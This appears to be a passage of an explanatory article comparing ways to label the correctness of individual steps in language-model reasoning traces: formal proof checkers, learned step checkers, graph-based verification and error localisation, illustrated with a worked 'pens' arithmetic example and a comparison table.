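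If the checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the assumptions in the file, provided that the checker works and the basic rules are consistent. This doesn't depend on how persuasive the step sounds or whether the final answer is right, so a false claim isn't accepted just because it doesn't affect the final answer. If the search finds no proof, the statement may be false or the proof may be too hard to find, so labeling the statement false requires a proof of its negation.

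The guarantee covers the formal statement, not the sentence in the trace. Before the checker can test "8 are broken", the translator has to write down the number of broken pens given in the problem. If the translator writes 6, the checker can refute the step, but if the translator copies the 8 from the trace as an assumption, the checker will accept the step.

A translation can also look right and mean something else. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at 0, so 5 − 8 = 0 is a theorem. A trace might include the steps that a box holds 5 pens, 8 of them are broken, and therefore 0 are usable. Lean would accept a literal translation of the last step, even though a box of 5 pens can't contain 8 broken ones. The formal statement still has to be checked against the text, and if a language model does this, the label again depends partly on that model's judgment.

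A program verifier checks whether the work so far is sound, while labels from continuations estimate whether the model will succeed. In *VerMCTS* (2024), a language model writes a program in parts, and a verifier checks each partial program. If a partial program fails, nothing written afterwards can fix it. If it passes, the method gives it the highest possible score, although the model may never finish the program.

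### What it takes to learn a step checker

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) point out that formal methods don't extend directly to many of the areas where people use language models, and instead study what a learned checker can guarantee. Their checker reads the problem and the trace so far, and decides whether the newest step is a valid inference, assuming the earlier steps are correct. After the first faulty step, its verdicts can be anything. The labels therefore mark the first error but don't show whether a step makes progress.

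The theory separates soundness mistakes, where the checker accepts a bad step, from completeness mistakes, where it rejects a good one. Earlier work led by Balcan showed that ruling out soundness mistakes altogether can be much harder than learning a checker that is usually right. Suppose the right checker is one of about a million candidates. The number of examples needed to learn one that is usually right grows with a measure called the VC dimension, which is at most 20 for a set of that size. Guaranteeing that the checker never accepts a bad step can require a number of examples that grows with the number of candidates.

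Allowing a checker even one soundness mistake, which means accepting a bad step, can greatly reduce the number of good steps it rejects. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possible steps is bad, and the checker is told the correct answer after each verdict. If it must never accept the bad step, it has to reject every new step until it finds that one, and may wrongly reject all 999 good steps. If it may make one soundness mistake, it can accept every step until it meets the bad one, and it never rejects a good step. Balcan and colleagues prove exactly how far one kind of mistake can be traded for the other.

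A good checker can greatly improve a weak model's results. A model that writes a correct next step only 10% of the time would almost never complete 20 steps without an error. With a perfect checker and up to 66 attempts at each step, it would succeed about 98% of the time. If the checker is imperfect, its most serious mistakes are soundness mistakes, where it accepts a wrong step, because the model then builds on that step. If the checker rejects a correct step, the model can try again.

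The model's later steps depend on what the checker has accepted, so the checker has to learn from the traces that result from its own verdicts. Balcan and colleagues prove that learning only from a record of an expert's verdicts can increase the rate of soundness mistakes by a factor proportional to the VC dimension.

A program can label steps without an expert if each problem has a small set of correct traces and the developer has all of them. The program checks whether each step continues one of those traces. In ordinary mathematics, the same argument can be worded and ordered in countless ways, so a program with an incomplete list would label many true steps as wrong.

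### Following the links between steps

In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues arrange a trace as a graph with arrows from premises to conclusions. A language model checks the premises first. A step passes only if all its premises have passed and the model accepts the inference from them. In the pens trace, "3 times 12 is 38" should fail. The process normally stops there, but even if it continued, the subtraction couldn't pass because it uses a failed premise.

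For formal arguments, each unit in the graph can be a single statement. For ordinary prose, Fang and colleagues group statements into paragraphs, because a program often misidentifies the exact premises of individual sentences. Grouping makes the checks more robust, but each label then covers a whole paragraph instead of one statement. The graph ensures that the verdicts follow the structure of the argument, but a language model still produces each verdict and can be wrong.

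A checker that reads the steps in order can also flag the wrong one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, note that an error may look acceptable at first and become visible only later. Suppose a problem describes 3 boxes of 12 pens, but a trace misreads it as "3 boxes of 21 pens" and then says "3 times 12 is 36". A checker that overlooks the misreading may flag the second line, which is correct. Their method also tests whether each step supports the one after it. If a step seems to follow from the earlier text but doesn't fit what comes next, the method examines that part more closely and compares possible sources of the error.

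A perfect checker wouldn't need this second test, because a false step can't follow from true premises and would fail the first one. Real checkers miss errors, so later steps can give them useful evidence.

### What each kind of label means

The methods can give the pens trace different labels even when each works as intended.

| Source | What a label of "true" means | Labels for the pens trace |
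|---|---|---|
| Continuations (hard labels) | The completer reached the correct answer from here at least once | (1,1,1), if it can repair the first error |
| Veracity Search | The label fits the problem, the trace and the known answer, according to the model's own probabilities | (1,1,1) or (0,0,1), depending on how the model reads the steps |
| Formal check | A checker accepted a proof of a formal version of the step | (0,0,1), if the translation uses 6 broken pens |

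Labels from continuations suit a developer who wants to know which unfinished solutions are worth pursuing. They require only problems with known answers, but they reflect a step's truth only as far as it affects the chance of reaching the correct answer. Veracity Search is meant to judge whether steps are true, but the answer helps it judge only the steps that affect that answer. Formal checks are the most reliable method for steps that are easy to translate into formal language, such as calculations, but they offer little for a claim like "this clause is ambiguous".

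Combining these labels in one training set can therefore give a reward model contradictory examples. The step "3 times 12 is 38" would be labeled good in the data from continuations and false in the data from formal checks.
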